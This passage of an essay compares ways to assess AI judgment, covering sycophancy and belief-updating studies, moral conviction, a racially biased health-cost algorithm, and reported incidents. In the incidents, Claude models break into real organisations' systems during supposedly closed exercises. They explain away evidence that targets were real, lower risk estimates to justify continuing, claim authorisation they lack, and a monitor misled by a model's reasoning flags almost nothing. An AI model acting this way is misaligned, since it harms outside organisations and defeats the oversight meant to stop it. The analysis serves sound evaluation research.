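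When the same person repeats an objection, the repeats should hardly change the odds, because someone who has objected once will probably object again whether the answer is right or wrong. If the daughter objects three times and the assistant treats each objection as fresh evidence, the odds it gives its answer fall from 9:1 to 3:1, then to 1:1, then to 1:3. Its confidence drops from 90% to 25%, even though only the first objection was new evidence. If three doctors objected independently, each objection would be new evidence.

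A good reason can justify a much larger change. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of the diagnosis behind its survival figure when the daughter reports that the pathologist has now found a slower-growing tumour. If such a report would follow 50% of wrong diagnoses and 1% of right ones, the odds that the original diagnosis was right fall from 9:1 to 9:50, and the assistant should be only about 15% sure of it.

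Developers can estimate these rates from past conversations in which they know the right answers, though the rates will differ between oncologists and frightened relatives. They should also allow for questions that prompt useful rechecking. Johnson and colleagues cite work in which asking a model "could you be wrong?" led it to consider possible errors and biases. A model that rechecks its arithmetic after such a question and finds a mistake should correct it, because the rechecking gave it a new reason even if the question didn't.

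### Giving way and refusing to budge

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured firmness and revision separately in four small open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify). When a model answered correctly, they replied with something like "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?", where X was wrong. When it answered incorrectly, they gave it a reference note with evidence for the right answer. In some trials they presented the same note as the user's opinion.

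| Model | Abandoned a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after the note | Corrected it when the note was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones after seeing evidence. Qwen3 was much firmer under pressure, but it still failed to correct 46% of its errors when it had the note. The pressure carried some information, since a user who names an alternative might know something, but that could hardly justify abandoning seven right answers in ten.

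Ma and colleagues then tried to train the models to be firmer. On a fact-checking dataset, this made Llama-3.1 less likely to abandon a right answer, by 33 percentage points, but also less likely to correct a wrong one after the note, by 54 points. Training it to revise made it correct more errors on a set of mathematics problems, but also give in to pressure more often. When they trained for both at once, the two abilities failed to improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

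Larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. In one comparison, they added a claim that contradicted the model's answer and attributed it either to the user or to a credible source, such as a textbook or an expert. Half of these claims were correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time.

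A test that measured only resistance to users would rank Opus 5 far above Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also resisted claims from a textbook, including correct ones, while Sonnet 5 accepted claims from nearly any source. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these figures don't describe its current ones, but it would be easy to mistake stubbornness for good grounding again.

Shapira and colleagues found little support, on factual questions, for the common view that sycophancy, the tendency to defer too much to users, comes from a wish to please them. In some trials they told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and the user's false claim swayed the models about as much as in other trials. The models also followed a source more often the more accurate they were told it was, and usually preferred a credible source to the user when the two conflicted. So they weigh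 sources, but they give too much weight to a user's unsupported word.

The two behaviours also depend on some of the same weights, at least in the two small open-weight models that Shapira and colleagues studied. They found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophancy, and set them to zero. The models then deferred to users less but also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, while their general abilities barely changed. A developer who removes sycophancy should therefore check whether the model has also lost useful behaviours.

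### Consistent with what?

Both studies depended on questions with known answers. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) developed a method in *BASIL* for questions without known answers. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true or false, and how likely the outcome is given that evidence. The last figure can be calculated from the others using Bayes' theorem, so any difference between the model's answer and the calculated figure is an error by the model's own standards. They then repeat the question with somebody else's opinion added, and again with the user's, to measure how much more the user's opinion influences the model.

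In the earlier example, suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer and estimates that users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. After an objection, its confidence should fall to 75%. If it falls to 50%, the model has overreacted by 25 points, and we can tell this without knowing the right answer.

Across three tasks, Atwell and colleagues found robust evidence that models shifted towards the user's view. The shift usually increased errors in models that already overreacted to evidence. It could accidentally move models that underreacted closer to the Bayesian answer, which Atwell and colleagues describe as being right for the wrong reason.

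The weakness of this method is that a model can reason consistently from bad assumptions. If it estimated that users object to 90% of wrong answers and only 1% of right ones, its confidence in an answer could drop from 90% to 9% after a single complaint, and it would still pass. Consistency is worth testing, but a developer also has to compare the model's estimates with how users actually behave.

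### When plausible wording replaces checking

All these tests concern behaviour, which some critics think misses the main problem. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people and language models form judgments in very different ways, even when their answers look alike. They list seven differences, including grounding, experience, causal reasoning and metacognition. They call it "Epistemia" when plausible wording replaces evaluation, giving people "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

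If this is right, a model resembles the assistant that guessed the survival figure. Its true statements are weak knowledge at best, because it generated them based on how they sounded. This would also explain why users find errors hard to notice, since a fluent sentence about a registry entry reads the same whether or not anyone checked the registry.

*Beyond Epistemia*, a 2026 reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, accepts their warning but objects to their comparison. It points out that they consider people together with their bodies, societies and institutions but reduce the machine to its text generator, so the contrast comes partly from their premises. A doctor without a laboratory, colleagues or reference books would also have to rely on what sounds right. An AI agent that searches a registry and checks the entry has a source that others can inspect, even if its text generator works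 as Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe.

The test results also suggest that models don't always give an answer just because it sounds right. A model that did would have a hallucination rate close to 100%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%, which means it almost always held back when it didn't have the answer. This doesn't prove that Argon evaluates evidence as a person would, but it somehow separates many questions it can answer from those it can't.

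The warning about users seems sound in any case. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which conversations with agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also trusted these models more and rated them as less biased. If the assistant yields to the daughter and doubles the figure, she may become surer of it than before she asked, although neither has learned anything about the disease.

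### Moral conviction

Suppose the grower asks an assistant whether it would be all right to pump the low well dry. The assistant says it would be wrong, and the grower disagrees. What would make the assistant's conviction well grounded?

The verdict depends partly on facts. The assistant might believe that the village has no other source of water, and calibration applies to that belief in the usual way. If the grower shows that the village has a second well with plenty of water, the assistant should probably change its verdict. But the verdict also depends on a moral claim, perhaps that one person's income doesn't justify leaving others without water. Possible grounds for this claim include the consequences for everyone affected, the rights of the villagers, an agreement they would all accept, and the claim's fit with judgments about other cases that we have good reason to trust. Philosophers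 disagree about which of these matter most.

Calibration is hard to apply to moral claims. To give the assistant a Brier score, we would need to know which of its moral convictions were right, and nobody has a way to establish that independently of moral argument. Scoring the convictions against majority opinion would measure how well the assistant predicts opinion. In a society that accepted slavery, an assistant that scored very well on that measure would have been confident that slavery was acceptable.

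Degrees of confidence still make sense without a score. A thoughtful person can be more certain that it is wrong to torture someone for fun than that it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings. The grower's assistant could be very sure that the grower should consult the village but much less sure how many litres it would be fair to take. Such differences in confidence are especially important when the values involved don't fit on one scale. Johnson and colleagues describe the aim of wise reasoning in such cases as seeing the situation as clearly as possible, rather than finding a single correct answer.

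The pushback calculation has the same difficulty as calibration, because we don't know how often people object to right and wrong moral claims. A villager's objection can still matter, because "You'd be taking the water we wash our children with" may be new information about who would be harmed, and it comes from somebody with a stake in the decision. The grower's fifth "It's my land" adds no new fact or argument.

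Atwell and colleagues included moral judgments among their tasks, but they note that Bayesian consistency isn't a test of moral correctness. It can reveal that a model changed its verdict because of the user's opinion, but a consistent model could start from terrible values. A model that is firm about facts also may not be firm about morals. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that deferring to users on facts and excessively validating their moral views share a mechanism.

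Reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is another way to support a moral conviction. We start with judgments about particular cases that we made when we were calm and had nothing to gain from them. We then look for principles that would explain those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever has less support, and we continue until the principles and judgments fit together. Later philosophers extended the method to include relevant facts and broader theories, such as theories about what people need to live well.

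The grower might begin with the principle that whoever owns the land may use all the water under it. This conflicts with the judgment that it would be wrong to let the village go thirsty, so the grower changes the principle to exempt water that others need for drinking and washing. The grower might then use the new principle to correct another judgment, such as that families who arrived recently have a weaker claim. Those families need to drink as much as anybody, so the grower has to give up that judgment unless there is a better reason for it.

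This gives a conviction support beyond its holder's confidence, without requiring certainty about any one principle. Its main weakness is that people who start from different judgments can reach different results, each of them coherent. Making prejudices consistent with one another doesn't justify them. The restriction to calm, disinterested judgments removes some prejudices, but people can be calm and sincere about a prejudice they have never questioned.

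Even so, the method suggests a test that developers could use. Suppose the grower points out that last week the assistant told another farmer to pump in what seem to be the same conditions. This is a good reason to reconsider, though it isn't a new fact about the well. The assistant should either identify a relevant difference, such as a second source of water, or change one verdict. Two assessors could often agree on whether it did so, even if they disagreed about the village's claim. But an assistant that withdrew its warning and told both farmers to pump would also pass the test.

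## What does each version detect in two real failures of judgment?

The well and the hospital room are invented, and invented cases tend to suit the points they illustrate, so two documented failures make a fairer test. In one, a health-care algorithm accurately predicted the wrong thing. In the other, AI models broke into real computer systems during exercises that were supposed to be closed.

We apply four accounts to each failure, in this order: an accuracy score, which is the baseline the others have to beat; the four-level hierarchy; Eduardo's five functions; and the metacognitive account, which defines wisdom largely as skill in managing one's own strategies. For each account, we ask where an assessor would place the failure, whether they could have placed it there beforehand, what check the account would have prompted, and whether a second assessor would probably agree. The verdicts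 are our own, and nobody has tested them on real assessors.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes of one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using records from 2013 to 2015.

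The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The gap arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. The algorithm therefore rated patients who had received less care as healthier, which made them less likely to be offered more.

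To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A simple headcount would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients already looked over-represented, with 17.7% of the selected group but only about 12% of the records.

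### Four readings of the algorithm

The algorithm would have earned an acceptable accuracy score for predicting cost. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so its predictions were about equally good for both. Scoring the same predictions against chronic conditions would have exposed the failure, and the hospital had the records to do this at any time, but somebody first had to doubt that cost was the right target. Two assessors would agree on the accuracy score, but they could easily both be using the wrong target. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

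An assessor using the four-level hierarchy could place the failure at any of three levels, and two assessors would probably choose different ones. The developers misread bills as a measure of need (information), built a selection rule on them (knowledge) and pursued the wrong objective (wisdom). Ackoff's remark about doing the wrong thing righter fits the case well, and his definition of wisdom might have prompted someone to ask whether predicting cost was right. But the developers could reasonably have answered that it was, because the programme was partly meant to save money, and the question doesn't lead to any particular check.

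The five functions do better because Eduardo assigns critical appraisal to understanding, and warns that accurate prediction of a target doesn't show that the target represents what matters for the decision. A developer who took this seriously would compare the scores with a direct measure of illness in each group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. But Eduardo cites their study as an example, so the framework's success here is partly hindsight. Two assessors might also recommend the same check but assign it to different functions, because in Eduardo's own insurance example, some version of the warning that cost differs from medical need appears under all five.

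The metacognitive account applies to the people in this case, because the algorithm had no strategies to manage. Its developers relied on the rule of thumb that the sickest patients cost the most. If they had practiced context adaptability, they would have asked which patients break the rule, and if they had sought other perspectives, they would have consulted people who struggle to get appointments. They could have done both beforehand. Still, one assessor might call the lapse a lack of humility and another a failure to monitor outcomes.

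The hospital had people who could monitor outcomes. Doctors saw extra information about the patients referred to them, yet only 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection at the same rates within each band of risk scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have produced 26.9%. Human judgment evidently corrected little, though these figures don't isolate the doctors' judgment because administrative rules also affected enrolment.

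Changing the target corrected much more of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms in the same way to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in data on 3.7 million patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given risk score by 84%.

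### Exercises that reached real systems

The second failure involves AI systems that could reason about their situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in exercises where a model had to break into a mock target and find hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. The task called for an attack, so the models' misjudgment was about whom they could attack.

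| Model | What it took the outside systems to be | Main concern about its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulation | It explained away strong evidence that they were real |
| Internal research model | Parts of a replica of the internet | It investigated, then favoured the convenient answer |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | It almost never asked whether it had permission |
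| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It tried to give up eight times, but never questioned its permission |

Anthropic identifies two recurring problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a readiness to continue with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic has studied the Opus 4.6 incident less closely than the others.

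The clearest evidence of bias comes from a test that showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%.

Researchers also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. In replays from one point in the incident, the model said that its target might be real about 11% of the time without clearer signs of a real system and 88% of the time with them, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When the model read an explicit message that the system was real, it always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

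In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 1 unit and that attacking a real organisation does *H* units of harm. Going ahead is then better only if

0.05 × *H* < 0.95 × 1, which means *H* < 19.

Breaking into a stranger's systems is surely more than 19 times as bad as completing an exercise is good, so the model should have stopped even by its own estimate. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% without new evidence. At 1%, the limit on *H* rises to 99, which makes it easier to justify continuing.

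### Four readings of the incidents

An accuracy score would have detected some of this, because a developer could mark a model's statement that its surroundings are simulated as right or wrong, and assessors would agree on the mark. But Mythos 5 would have looked fairly competent on a quiz about separate pieces of evidence. Opus 4.7 would have done well when asked whether the company was real, which it answered correctly 89% of the time. Its mistake was about permission, which nobody had thought to test. The models' persistence might even have raised a score that counted completed exercises.

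The four levels distinguish two of the models fairly well. Mythos 5 misinterpreted the signs, which is a failure of information, while Opus 4.7 had the right information about the company and still did the wrong thing, which is a failure of wisdom. But in the replays, clearer evidence improved what Mythos 5 said about its target and not how it acted, so a second assessor could reasonably call its failure one of wisdom too. If applied beforehand, the hierarchy would have prompted only the question of whether an attack was right, and Opus 4.7 could have answered that it was doing its assigned task.

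A more useful question in Eduardo's wisdom function is who may authorise an action. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of follow-up answers that it had authorisation. When researchers then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model answered every time that its actions were not permitted. A developer could have asked a model these questions before release, and two assessors would probably agree on whether it could name a source of permission.

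Anthropic's tests of an automated monitor support Eduardo's advice to keep appraisal separate from generation, and to treat one model's output as open to challenge when another model uses it. The monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. Eduardo's paper appeared after the incidents but doesn't discuss them, so the match is less circular than in the hospital case. But we already knew what had gone wrong when we selected the relevant advice.

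The metacognitive account suggests a different precaution, which is to test models in unfamiliar situations with conflicting clues. Johnson and colleagues count situations far beyond past experience among the problems that call for wisdom. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, and its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

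But an assessor could easily score the account's strategies wrongly. The research model used roughly 50,000 tokens of reasoning and experiments to examine whether the internet it had reached was real. An assessor looking for humility or input seeking could find plenty of both, yet the model reached the wrong conclusion, and did so again in 75% of replays. The cause may have been motivated reasoning, which none of the six strategies specifically guards against.

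### What assessors agreed about

Anthropic's reports show how labels can change. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Less than six weeks later, the company attributed the models' behaviour to two forms of misalignment. It had good reason to change its mind, having run many more experiments by then. Yet its researchers still sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its own reasoning.

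The July report also described it as encouraging that the research model had stopped once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed the incident from that point, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases. Its good decision may have been luck, and an assessor who judged it by the outcome would have missed that.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. One comparison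 is weak evidence, but it suggests that assessors will agree more easily on what a system did than on which mental process failed.

### Scores on the four tests

A usable specification must distinguish better responses from worse when the facts are the same, lead assessors to agree, apply before the outcome is known, and give developers something to train or test on. Our scores for the two cases follow.

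| Account | Same facts, different quality | Agreement | Beforehand | Training or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | No | Yes, once assessors share a target | Yes, using past records | Yes |
| Four levels | Only by calling one response unwise | Unlikely | Yes, but with no definite check | No |
| Five functions | Partly | More on checks than on names | Yes | Partly |
| Metacognitive account | Partly | More on behaviour than on strategies | Yes | Partly |

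The five functions and the metacognitive account get partial credit where they lead to a narrow question, such as whether patients with the same score are equally ill or who gave permission for an attack. With both, the developer has to think of that question.

Some of Anthropic's training tasks show how specific a usable standard has to be. The tasks are impossible to complete legitimately, and a model is rewarded only for accepting this. The task's writer has to decide in advance which response to reward, but doesn't have to define wisdom. A version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of alignment tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better).

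### Would the labels fit anything?

A sceptic could object that we knew both cases had gone wrong before we tried to locate the failure. With enough categories, an assessor can always find one that fits. We found a failure in both cases with each of the last three accounts, and we never tested those accounts on a sound decision to see whether we would find one there too.

A blind labelling study could answer this. Researchers would collect 200 real decisions from hospitals, insurers and tests of AI agents, half of them failures and half sound. They would describe each one using only what people could have known at the time, and disguise any famous cases. They would then randomly assign assessors to six groups. Four would each use one of the accounts compared here. The fifth would answer plain questions about what could go wrong, for whom, and what they would check. The sixth would use Eduardo's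 functions with the names removed, to test whether the names add anything.

Each assessor would state how likely the decision was to be a failure, choose the category where any failure lay, and propose one check. A separate panel, not told which group proposed each check, would judge whether the check would have exposed the problem.

The sound decisions are essential because they reveal false alarms. Suppose one group flags 90 of the 100 failures but also 85 of the 100 sound decisions. Only 51% of its flags are correct, so it does little better than chance. A group that flags 70 failures and 20 sound decisions misses more failures, but 78% of its flags are correct.

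The researchers would also have to correct agreement for chance, because two assessors guessing among four levels will agree more often than two guessing among five functions. If both pairs agree half the time and use each label equally often, Cohen's kappa is 0.33 for the levels and 0.38 for the functions. With 100 failures, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a group that catches 70% of them and one that catches 50%, provided the judgments are independent.

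If the hierarchy group did no better than the group with plain questions, developers would have little reason to use the hierarchy. We expect the five functions to do better than the four levels, and to do about as well with their names removed.

The hardest part would be creating the answer key, because another panel would have to decide which decisions were failures. In the hospital case, this means deciding that the programme should serve the sickest patients rather than save the most money. If the researchers kept only the decisions on which that panel agreed, the results would be more reliable, but the study would exclude disputes about whose interests should come first, like the one over the well.
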